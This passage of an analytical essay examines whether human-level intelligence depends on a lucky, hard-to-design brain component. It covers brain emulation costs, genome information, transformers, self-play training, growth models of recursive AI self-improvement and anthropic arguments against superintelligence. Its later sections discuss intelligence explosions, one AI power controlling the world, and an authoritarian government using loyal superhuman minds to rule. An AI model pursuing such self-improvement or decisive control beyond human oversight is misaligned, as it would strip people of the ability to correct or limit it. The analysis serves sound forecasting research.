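Extracting H requires more knowledge. Companies do something similar when they have lost the source code of an old program. They run the program inside an emulator and write new software around it. This works because someone knows the program's inputs and outputs, but nobody knows H's inputs and outputs or which neurons belong to it.

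H may have been a new rule for how neurons throughout the cortex adjust their connections, rather than a separate part of the brain. Nobody could cut out such a rule, but someone who identified it might be able to write it in a few lines of code. Copying the human solution would then require a discovery in neuroscience rather than a brain scan.

In *Computation complexity of AGI design*, Squark also predicted that copying a brain would be too expensive, and the legal barriers too high, for any small group or private company. Squark thought the most likely builder was a government running a project like Apollo, and probably an authoritarian government, since prevailing attitudes in liberal countries would rule the project out. Private companies have instead led the development of AI, and they did not start by scanning brains.

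### How far brain copying has got

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A model that only matches the outputs is a simulation. To build an emulation, researchers need a map of the brain's connections (a connectome), recordings of living neurons, and a computer model that fits both. The table shows roughly what maps and recordings they have.

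| Animal | Neurons | Largest detailed map | Largest simultaneous recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | whole nervous system | about half the neurons |
| Fruit fly | about 150,000 | whole brain | tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | about a million neurons |
| Human | about 86 billion | about a millionth of the brain | small samples from patients |

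The mouse map covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software traced most of it, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. In the human sample, people have fully checked 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

The cost of mapping neurons is falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it was $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would lower the total to $86 billion. Most of the expense is in proofreading, or checking the software's tracing of neurons. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to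 $300 million and proofreading it another $7 billion to $21 billion.

A connectome is not enough to emulate a brain. Electron microscopes reveal little about the molecules that determine how strongly one neuron affects another, and nobody can yet reliably work out what a circuit does from its structure. Recordings of neural activity could provide the missing information, but no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see individual signals. Researchers also disagree about which details an emulation needs. Models of the worm reproduce some of its behaviour, and models of the fly's brain predict how certain circuits respond during feeding and grooming, but they are far from complete emulations.

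According to the report's summary, emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade and cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away. The delay is partly due to how few people work directly on the problem, which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate at fewer than 500 worldwide.

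Emulating a fly would teach researchers how to emulate brains, but it may not help them find H. If H appeared between apes and humans, no fly or mouse has it, and engineers would have to copy a human brain. Physical limits severely restrict recording from human brains, and many of the experiments would be unethical.

### What the genome can hold

An image of a human brain detailed enough to trace every connection would take up more than 2 × 10^21 bytes, yet every child grows a brain from a single cell. On this basis, one reader argued in reply to Squark that however lucky evolution was, development now produces a human brain more than a hundred million times a year, so scientists can study how it happens.

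The instructions are also surprisingly short. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record:

3.1 × 10^9 × 2 = 6.2 × 10^9 bits, or about 775 megabytes.

A list of the brain's connections would be far longer. The brain has roughly 10^14 synapses, and picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so just naming the target of each synapse would take

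10^14 × 36 = 3.6 × 10^15 bits, or about 450 terabytes.

Listing the brain's connections would take nearly 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. Genes must therefore encode rules for growing a brain, and chance and experience must determine much of the rest.

The part that separates humans from other apes is even smaller. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, and roughly half of those changes happened on the human side. An efficient list of the human changes would take around 23 megabytes, not counting longer insertions and deletions. Most of these changes probably have no effect. If H arose after the two lineages split, the genetic changes behind it are among these differences.

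Engineers who wanted to copy human intelligence might therefore need far less information than a connectome contains. But they could not simply run the genome as a program, because DNA does nothing without the molecules that read it, and turning genes into a brain also depends heavily on ordinary chemistry. They would have to simulate these processes or understand them well enough to skip them.

The small size of the genome also doesn't show that evolution found the instructions easily. A 20-digit door code fits on a slip of paper, but a machine that tried a thousand codes a second could take 3 billion years to find it. Likewise, Hard Intelligence requires about 3,300 bits of luck, which would fit in fewer than 1,700 letters of DNA. The genome could hold that nearly two million times over.

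Copying might therefore be feasible where designing is not, and might take only a few principles that neuroscientists could discover and programmers could use.

### What present AI systems owe to the brain

AI developers have borrowed some principles from brains. Artificial neurons descend from a 1943 model by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, in which a neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get rewards, draws partly on experiments on animals. But the *transformer*, the design behind nearly all large language models, came from work on machine translation.

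A transformer handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as lists of numbers. Its central operation is *attention*. For each token i, the network computes a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i, each a list of d numbers. It then compares the query of token i with the key of every token j that it is allowed to see, and gives token j the weight

w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d).

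Token i then receives the weighted average of the values, Σ_j w_ij v_j. In "Maria lent Tom her bike because he had missed the bus", a trained network might give "Tom" a high weight when it processes "he". Nobody has found a brain circuit that compares each new word directly with thousands of exact records of earlier ones. There is also no good evidence that brains learn by the method developers use to train these networks. The State of Brain Emulation summary calls modern AI architectures fundamentally different from brains and compares AI to glass crystals that imitate a diamond's sparkle.

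The search that led to the transformer was small compared with evolution's. Translation systems already used attention alongside an older kind of network. In 2017, a team at Google removed the older network, kept the attention, and got better translations. Training their best model took three and a half days on eight chips. The team relied on hunches and on what had worked before, and didn't know how general the design would be.

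This history counts against the strong form, since systems whose designs owe little to neuroscience can now converse on almost any subject, write software and solve difficult mathematical problems. Squark's own comments on the post give a rough way to judge how significant this is. They distinguish the simple pattern matching of the neural networks of the time from finding patterns that language or logic can express, such as noticing that every number in a sequence is prime. Squark considered the second kind fundamental to conscious thought, and language models now find many patterns of this kind.

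Squark also wrote that the hard step, if it exists, must lie beyond the intelligence of current AI software. Each new ability that a machine acquires without a copied brain therefore leaves less for H to explain. A defender of the strong form can still reply that present systems lack some essential part of human intelligence. The most direct tests of this reply require a system to work out the rules of an unfamiliar task. But scores on these tests can depend on the software around the model and on how much time and money the testers allow, as well as on the model itself.

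### What human text carries

The weak form fits present systems much better. A language model begins as a network of random numbers, and developers adjust the numbers until the network predicts human text well. If it gives the correct next token a probability P, its error on that token is

−log₂ P bits,

so it scores 1 bit for a probability of one half and 3 bits for one eighth. To predict the total at the bottom of an invoice, it helps to be able to add up the items. Training on enough text might therefore recover whatever H contributes to what people write, without anyone knowing what H is.

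Zanichelli and colleagues give an example of what this kind of copying can miss. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the author's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably invent an answer, because the diary contains far less information than the brain that produced it. This is a good reason to doubt that text could reproduce a particular person. It matters less for general intelligence, since engineers need only what capable people have in common, and they have the writing of millions of authors.

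Human text also contains much that natural selection did not produce. People with brains much like ours developed long division, contract law and calculus over thousands of years by learning from one another and correcting mistakes. No child would reinvent all this alone. If language models need human text mainly for such knowledge, they depend on it much as people do, and this dependence is not evidence that the brain's design was a lucky accident.

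Human data may limit machines as well as help them. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating humans can make a system competent at many tasks but probably not superhuman at most important ones, because human data don't contain discoveries that nobody has made. David Silver led work on game-playing AI at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. They imagine a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, which might use spirits to explain physical events. To do better, it would have to make predictions and check them against the world.

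Silver and Sutton therefore want systems to learn mainly from their own actions, with rewards based on measurable results. A system that designs materials, for instance, could be rewarded for the material's strength instead of an expert's opinion of the design. In a Heidelberg talk reported by Physics World, Silver said that giving a machine the knowledge humans already have doesn't answer the deepest question for AI, which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. He and Sutton would still use some human data, and they expect a small amount to make a large amount of independent learning possible.

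### Practice in place of examples

Games provided the first convincing cases of learning without human examples. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning from games between strong human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero then used the same method to learn chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go.

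AlphaZero's neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win, and a search program uses both to look ahead and choose a better move. After each game, training adjusts the network to agree more closely with the search and with the final result. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better moves to learn from. Silver and Sutton note that AlphaZero discovered strategies that changed how people play. They also concede that such systems did not progress from simulations with a single, precisely defined reward to open-ended problems in the real world.

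Mathematics lies in between, because a computer can check a formal proof even though there is no list of rules for finding one. Silver and Sutton describe AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and then generated 100 million more by practising. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Language models can practise too. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked solutions to imitate. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each a score r_i. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its *advantage*,

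A_i = (r_i − average score) / (standard deviation of the scores).

If 4 out of 16 answers are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training therefore favours whatever reasoning led to the correct answers. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that the reward depended only on whether the answer was right and in the required format. R1-Zero still began to reconsider its first attempts and try other approaches. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages, so DeepSeek used some supervised examples in the next version.

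DeepSeek removed human examples from only one stage of R1-Zero's training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3, which had already learned from an enormous amount of text. R1-Zero may have learned from that text how people check their work, and reinforcement learning may then have made it check its own work more often.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, also removed the human questions. A single language model sets programming exercises and then solves them. Each exercise involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to supply whichever one is missing. An ordinary Python interpreter runs the code and checks the answer. For setting an exercise, the model earns

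1 − (its average success rate on that exercise),

except that it earns nothing if it always succeeds or always fails. An exercise that it solves a quarter of the time is worth 0.75, while an impossible one is worth 0. This encourages the model to set exercises that are hard but within reach.

The table shows average scores on three coding tests and six mathematics tests, before and after this training. The labels 3B to 14B give the models' sizes in billions of adjustable numbers.

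| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |

The 7B model scored 50.4 overall, 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 examples chosen by people. It improved in mathematics even though it practised only on programming. Some individual results are less reliable because two of the mathematics tests have only 30 questions each. On one of them, its score rose from 3.3% to 10%, meaning it answered three questions correctly instead of one.

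"Zero data" here means no new data. All four models had already learned from human text and code, and what they had learned seems to have made a large difference. Llama gained 3.2 points overall and ended far behind where any of the Qwen models started. It gained only slightly more, 4.5 points, when other researchers trained it on questions chosen by people. Practice seems to have built on abilities the models already had, as you would expect if the weak form were true.

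### Starting from random numbers

A fairer test of the weak form has to begin without human data. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two small transformers, both starting from random numbers. One, the generator, writes short programs in a language with eight basic instructions. A computer runs the programs, and the other, the learner, tries to predict each byte of their output.

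Cowsik and colleagues took their inspiration from Solomonoff induction, which also considers every possible program. Most programs are useless for teaching, so the generator needs a reward for finding good ones. Rewarding difficulty would fail, because a program can make its output unpredictable just by adding random bytes. They reward a program with output y by the amount

|⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ (θ_past − θ_now)⟩|.

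Here ∇L(y) describes how the learner's error on y would change if you slightly adjusted each of the learner's numbers. The difference θ_past − θ_now records how far those numbers have moved during the latter half of the training done so far, and P rescales them. The reward is high when learning from y would continue the progress the learner has already been making. It is close to zero if the learner has mastered y, and low if y is mostly noise.

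Within about 500 rounds of training, the generator wrote programs that produce Fibonacci and geometric sequences. Neither kind appeared among 164 million programs drawn at random. With more computation, the learner got steadily better at predicting English text, images, speech and music, none of which it had trained on. Given a few examples, it could work out a new task such as reversing a string of characters, and it eventually did this almost perfectly.

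These results bear on Squark's analogy with Solomonoff induction, because a search guided by feedback found useful programs far sooner than a blind one. But they don't show that such a search could find general intelligence, since a program for the Fibonacci sequence is very simple. The transformers had fewer than 25 million adjustable numbers, less than a hundredth as many as the smallest model in the table above. Some human influence also remained, because Cowsik and colleagues used text and DNA data to choose the training settings, tried several rewards before choosing this one, and used a type of network that other researchers had developed for human language.

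They also don't see the method as a replacement for natural data. They distinguish universal structure, such as repetition and hierarchy, from contingent information, or facts about one particular world. Self-play might teach a machine to recognise a hierarchy, but it couldn't teach it the capital of France. The machine would have to get such facts from outside, though in principle many could come from cameras and instruments instead of human writing.

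For now, learning from human text seems to take less computation than learning from artificial data, even for universal structure. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, first trained models on patterns from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to local rules. The models then learned language up to 6% better and up to 1.6 times faster. But *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that, for the same total computation, training on natural language did as well as or better than starting with artificial data in every comparison. This held even when the models had only 100 million distinct tokens of text and had to train on them repeatedly. Artificial data helped when text was scarce and the extra computation wasn't counted.

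The label "synthetic" can also obscure how much training data comes from people. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a "fully synthetic" recipe for training language models, with almost 80 billion tokens of generated text. That text derives from 58,000 Wikipedia articles written by people, with about 1.4 million tokens generated per article on average.

### Which version is still believable?

The best argument for the strong form is that present systems may still lack something essential that, as far as anyone knows, exists only in the brain. If progress stalled well short of human abilities despite decades of varied effort, this would become a serious explanation. So far, it has little independent support. Engineers found a very general design after a short search, while working on translation, and brain emulation has contributed almost nothing to present AI's abilities. The strong form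 now looks improbable, though nobody has refuted it.

Supporters of the weak form can point out that every AI system with broad abilities has learned from human output. Systems trained without any have either mastered only a few games or been too small to do much, and artificial data has not beaten text for the same amount of computation. But developers would use human text even if they could manage without it, because it is plentiful and saves computation. The lack of a broadly capable system trained without it is therefore only weak evidence that none is possible. The experiments by Cowsik and colleagues give some reason to think that part of what models learn from text can come from computation alone.

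The weak form also supports Squark's argument much less than the strong one does. If human text is enough of a template, copying humans requires neither brain scans nor a government project, and companies have been doing it for years. Designing intelligence from scratch could still be intractable, as Squark suspects, without delaying human-level AI.

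## What would these limits mean for a fast takeoff?

Machines may reach human level by learning from human text, without anyone solving the problem that Squark thinks is intractable. But they would face that problem if they then tried to design something better, because there is no superhuman mind to copy. On Squark's account, they could refine E, the easy component of the human mind, but not H, the hard one, so their gains would eventually level off.

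### How high is the ceiling?

Even if nobody can improve H, the ceiling could be a long way up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study a case with a similar structure, in which an AI system combines two algorithms and AI can help to improve only one of them. Write A₁ for the efficiency of the fixed algorithm and A₂ for that of the improvable one. If the system has to run both and their computing costs add up, its overall efficiency A is given by

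1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Improving the second algorithm then brings a "growth spurt", which stalls once the first accounts for nearly all the cost.

Here H is the fixed algorithm and E is the improvable one. If each accounts for half of the resources the system uses, a perfect E would only double the system's efficiency. If E accounts for 99% of them, a perfect E would make the system 100 times as efficient. If the two efficiencies multiply instead, any improvement in E improves the whole system by the same proportion, and H imposes no ceiling. Squark's division of the mind gives no reason to prefer any of these cases.

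A better H is also unlikely to be as hard to find as the first. Hard Intelligence implies that no gradual path leads to a first workable design, but one could still lead from that design to better ones. Engineers with a copy of H could make small changes, test them and keep whatever helped. Squark therefore needs the further premise that no gradual path connects good designs to one another.

There is also little reason to expect a ceiling close to human level. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and machines face neither limit. Humans also began building civilisations soon, in evolutionary terms, after they became able to, so their intelligence may be near the minimum that a civilisation requires rather than the maximum possible.

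### A model of self-improvement

How quickly machines would approach any ceiling is a separate question, which a simple model can make precise. The model is only an illustration. Let I be a system's ability, with 0 as human level. Suppose its research output is proportional to e^(mI), and the work needed for the next small gain is proportional to e^(kI). The number m measures how much ability helps with research, and k measures how fast further gains get harder. Ability then grows at the rate

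dI/dt = e^(mI) / e^(kI) = e^((m − k)I),

in units chosen so that a system at human level improves by one point a year. The table shows how long it would take to reach three levels of ability.

| Points above human level | Runaway growth (m − k = 0.5) | Steady growth (m = k) | Slowing growth (m − k = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 years | 1 year | 1.3 years |
| 3 | 1.6 years | 3 years | 7 years |
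| 10 | 1.99 years | 10 years | 295 years |

When m exceeds k, each point of ability takes less time to gain than the last, and ability becomes infinite after 1/(m − k) years, or two years in this example. Real ability can't become infinite, so something the model leaves out, such as the supply of electricity, would have to slow growth long before then. When m equals k, ability rises by a point every year. When k exceeds m, growth never stops, but in this example each point takes 1.65 times as long as the last.

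Evolution's luck doesn't determine k or m. The amount of luck evolution needed reflects how hard it was to reach human level, where the model starts, while k measures how quickly the difficulty rises from there. The value of m depends on how much better a more capable mind is at research, and evolution did no research. In Squark's own account, natural selection improved E rapidly once H had appeared, so progress was easy just after an enormous piece of luck.

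Extreme luck might still be weak evidence for a high k, because if a search finds almost no workable designs, there may be few better ones near those it finds. But we can't get a value for k from this, and we would need one to compare with m to know which case applies.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each splitting atom causes more than one other atom to split, on average. In the first reactor, in 1942, the average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. Some of the neutrons that split the atoms came out after a delay. Without that delay, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, even with the same average. Similarly, the pace of self-improvement would depend on both how much each round gains and how long it takes. An AI system might rewrite its software in hours,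 but a new chip factory takes years to build.

Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", most problems require exponentially more computation for each further gain, so self-improvement soon slows to a stop. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, but no single system pulls far ahead. In an "intelligence explosion", a system improves itself fast enough to leave everyone else behind. Squark's argument supports the first outcome, or at least an explosion that stops early.

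### Faster and more numerous minds

Machines could bring about a fast takeoff even if their designs hardly improved. Shulman raised this possibility for brain emulations in 2008, during an online debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky that they later published as a book. An emulation is software, so anyone with enough computers could make a thousand copies of an expert without training them, and run them faster on better hardware.

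In the growth model, this multiplies the rate of improvement by a constant. If it makes research 100 times faster, the system with slowing growth gains three points in 25 days instead of seven years. Each point still takes longer than the last, so this is a fast takeoff without runaway growth. Squark expects engineers to copy the brain, and emulation is the most literal way to do it. Copying the brain could therefore lead to the rapid progress that Squark's argument seems to rule out.

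Hanson had already modelled an economy in which computers running emulations can replace skilled workers. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson predicted that such an economy would double every one to twelve months. None of the minds in the model is more intelligent than a human.

The effect depends on how many emulations the available chips could run. The roughly 20 million AI chips in use in August 2026 could together perform about 2 × 10^22 operations per second. If a brain takes 10^15 operations per second, they could run 20 million minds at human speed. They could run only about 200,000 if every neuron needed a realistic electrical model, and 20 to 200 if engineers had to divide each neuron into many compartments. These estimates ignore memory and communication needs, so the true numbers would be lower.

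Fast thinking also can't speed up everything. If experiments take 20% of a project's time and can't be shortened, researchers who think infinitely fast will finish it only five times faster.

### One power or several?

In *Computation complexity of AGI design*, Squark also considers whether superhuman intelligence would lead to a *singleton*, a single power that controls the world, or to several competing powers. Squark leans towards several at first, reasoning that engineers will find it easier to adjust E than to rewrite it and that a singleton would require the rewrite. This assumes that several groups can make the adjustments and that none of them can turn a small lead into a decisive one.

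The growth model shows when that assumption would fail. Suppose two projects follow the same path a month apart. With runaway growth at the rate in the table, the leader is less than 0.1 points ahead after its first month, but about 4.5 points ahead shortly before the end of the second year. With slowing growth, the gap shrinks over time. So if Squark is right that gains will level off, an outcome with several powers is more likely.

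Yudkowsky adds that a single winner is more likely if there are few projects, if they keep their methods secret, and if their designs differ so much that one system can't use another's improvements. A market in which AI developers trade improvements would make several powers more likely. He leans towards a single winner, mainly because he expects AI systems to gain a lot from improving themselves.

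Squark predicted that a government would build the first superhuman minds, on the assumption that engineers would have to copy a brain. The success of private companies has already weakened that prediction. Squark also worried that an authoritarian government would give such minds "extreme built-in loyalty" and use them to rule the world. This worry doesn't depend on copying brains, since a government might do the same with other kinds of AI. But the forecast of a world under one government is compatible with the forecast of competing powers only if the competition comes first, or if it takes place among minds that all serve the same government.

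### From chimpanzee to human

The best-known evidence for runaway growth comes from human evolution. Human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages separated only about 6 million years ago, yet humans have gone to the Moon. On this view, a modest improvement could just as suddenly take an AI system from unimpressive to far more capable than humans.

Yudkowsky uses this history to argue that improvements to the brain did not become much harder to find. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He allows that selection for intelligence may have become stronger over time, which could have hidden a growing difficulty, but he thinks this could not have hidden much. A mutation that raises its carrier's reproductive success by a fraction s has a chance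 of about 2s of spreading through a population of N individuals, and takes about

2 ln(N) / s

generations to do so. With a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the spread takes about 875 generations. If later mutations had brought only tiny advantages, hardly any would have spread, and the human brain would have stopped improving.

This limits how far the reproductive benefit of each mutation can have fallen, but not how far the gain in intelligence can have. Yudkowsky concedes that the two could differ if, for example, people strongly preferred mates who were even slightly cleverer than their rivals. AI researchers would get no such extra benefit from a small improvement.

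He also argues that if progress had become much harder, other species should have nearly caught up with us. For instance, chimpanzees might by now have a simple form of language. But Neanderthals and other close relatives of modern humans came near our level before they died out, so the gap today is wider than the one evolution originally produced.

The human record is also a biased sample. If brains improve faster in some lineages than in others, the first lineage to build a civilisation will probably be one of the fastest, and its members will be the ones who study the evidence. They will tend to overestimate how quickly brains normally improve, much as someone who studied only the most successful companies would overestimate how quickly companies grow.

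Yudkowsky considers a different selection effect, the hard-step model, and concludes that the time from *Australopithecus* to modern humans is too short for a hard step to be plausible. As the evidence from timing showed, this depends on when the step first became possible. If he is wrong and H did appear by luck during that time, the sudden gain would have come from H itself. A machine with a copy of H would already have that gain, and its designers would have no reason to expect a second one. So if Squark is right about H, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is poor evidence for a similar jump beyond human level.

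In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope attributes the gap to culture. Humans, unlike most animals, pass some of what they learn on to the next generation. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn is passed on, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. These figures are guesses, but the difference is so large that their exact values hardly matter.

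On this account, human brains improved gradually, but human abilities rose suddenly once learning could accumulate. AI developers can't get a similar sudden gain, because training already preserves what a system learns from one step to the next. Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data, but he expects it to be less abrupt than the rise in human abilities.

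Accumulated knowledge explains well why people with much the same brains went from stone tools to computers. It explains less well why chimpanzees, which also learn from one another, never built up knowledge as humans did. Some biological difference must have carried humans over a threshold, and AI systems might have thresholds of their own. But we can't infer from the gap between chimpanzees and humans where those thresholds are or how much a machine would gain by crossing one.

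### Do good ideas run out?

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that believers in an intelligence explosion assume extraordinary growth rates without enough evidence. Intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to increase a thousandfold, which is too slow for most versions of the idea. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. As a warning, Thorstad points to world population, which also grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century. A well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and Thorstad cites a projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

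He also argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, so the industry had to spend far more on it to keep chips improving at the same rate.

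In the growth model, these examples are good evidence that k is above zero. They are much weaker evidence about m, because researchers in those fields did not become more intelligent as their products improved. The chip industry kept its pace by adding people and money, and AI systems that do research could supply some of that extra effort. Thorstad is right that supporters of runaway growth must show that m exceeds k. But a fast takeoff may not require runaway growth if machines can think quickly and in large numbers.

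### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of computing power. Their condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

1. *The return to research*, meaning how fast algorithms become more efficient relative to how fast research effort grows. Both seem to have roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of about 1.
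2. *The proportional increase in research effort for each extra point of AI ability*. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores.
3. *The gain in ability from more efficient algorithms*. They estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time efficiency increases 2.7-fold.

The product exceeds 1 only if each extra index point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

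To estimate the actual figure, they compare two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point:

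ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09.

To meet the threshold, staff would have had to become about twelve times as productive. In the illustrative model, these estimates correspond to an m of about 0.09 and a k of about 0.15 per index point, which is the case of slowing growth. AI would keep improving as companies added chips and researchers, but its own contribution would be too small to sustain an acceleration.

This result is fragile. By one recent estimate, the efficiency of AI development as a whole is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research effort may now be growing more than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. The 9% is also an average over sixteen points. If the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of them would have added about 17%.

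In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect of each extra point is probably increasing.

Other measures suggest that AI is helping researchers more, but each has a weakness. The table shows some that Cunningham and colleagues collected, including figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

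| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their own productivity | about 4 times higher with AI | self-reported, and probably too high |
| METR's 2026 survey of technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times higher with AI | also self-reported |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | about 8 times more | more code need not mean more progress |
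| Research decisions by Claude Mythos Preview compared with people's, April 2026 | the model did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models | a company's test of its own model |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used to run AI for internal coding | up 100-fold in six months | measures use, not results |

These figures are hard to dismiss altogether, since they come from different methods and companies. But none directly measures how much faster AI itself is improving. Anthropic says delegating work to AI is already speeding up its development, but no system can yet design and build its own successor without people.

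Computing power may be the main bottleneck. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a company with a million automated researchers and no extra chips might have little for them to do. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily researchers' work can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They add that some better algorithms may help only in larger training runs, so progress could stall without more chips even if AI systems kept having good ideas.

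An acceleration might also be narrow. AI systems improve most easily at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster. They could become superhuman at such work long before they had the judgement to choose a new research direction. If so, rapid progress in coding and mathematics might come with much slower progress elsewhere. Squark's ceiling would produce a similar pattern, with fast gains in some abilities and almost none in others. To tell which explanation was right, researchers would have to test whether better data or more practice could improve the lagging abilities.

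### Two anthropic arguments against superintelligence

Some writers have used anthropic reasoning to argue that superintelligence is unlikely for reasons unrelated to research or computing power. Katja Grace's argument starts from the *Great Filter*, Hanson's name for whatever stops lifeless matter from developing into civilisations that spread visibly through space. The filter could come early, if life or intelligence rarely evolves, or late, if civilisations like ours rarely expand.

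Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely at first. On the early-filter hypothesis, one planet in a billion reaches our stage, and a tenth of those civilisations expand. On the late-filter hypothesis, one planet in a thousand reaches our stage, but only one civilisation in 10 million expands. Both imply that one planet in 10 billion produces an expanding civilisation, so they fit an empty sky equally well. Under SIA, the late-filter hypothesis becomes a million times as likely as the early-filter one, because it implies a million times as many observers in our position. The chance that our own civilisation will expand is then about 1 in 5 million. Since a superintelligent AI would probably spread through space, Grace infers that we are unlikely to build one.

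The argument fails if a superintelligence could stay at home or expand without being noticed. It also leaves open what the obstacle is, which might be a war that comes before advanced AI or a limit on interstellar travel that comes after it. SIA also seems to support a conflicting conclusion. As we saw earlier, it implies that we very likely live in a simulation, whose builders would probably have advanced AI already. The sky we see would then be weak evidence about how often civilisations expand. Squark's supporters can't use Grace's argument either, because SIA counts overwhelmingly against the idea that evolution needed extreme luck.

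*An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (Pereira, 2017) instead relies on a version of SSA. Ordinary SSA has trouble explaining why we are human if all conscious animals count as observers, since other animals vastly outnumber us. Pereira therefore proposes treating yourself as a random sample of all conscious experience, with larger minds counting for more. A human mind might then be typical even though humans are outnumbered.

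A superintelligent mind would account for far more conscious experience than a human one, and Pereira expects that if anyone built one, many would follow. Suppose that human-like minds make up half of all conscious experience if superintelligence stays rare across the universe, but only a thousandth if it becomes common. Finding that you are human would then favour superintelligence being rare by 500 to 1. Pereira concludes that we will probably not create superintelligence, but says the argument only lowers the probability and doesn't show what would stop us.

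Pereira considers two replies. One is that future computers might run simulations full of human-like minds, which would keep such minds typical, but he thinks simulations would contain too few of them. The other is that superintelligent machines might not be conscious, in which case they wouldn't affect the sample. He is unconvinced by the best-known argument for this, John Searle's Chinese room. But rejecting that argument doesn't show that machines would be conscious, as his conclusion requires.

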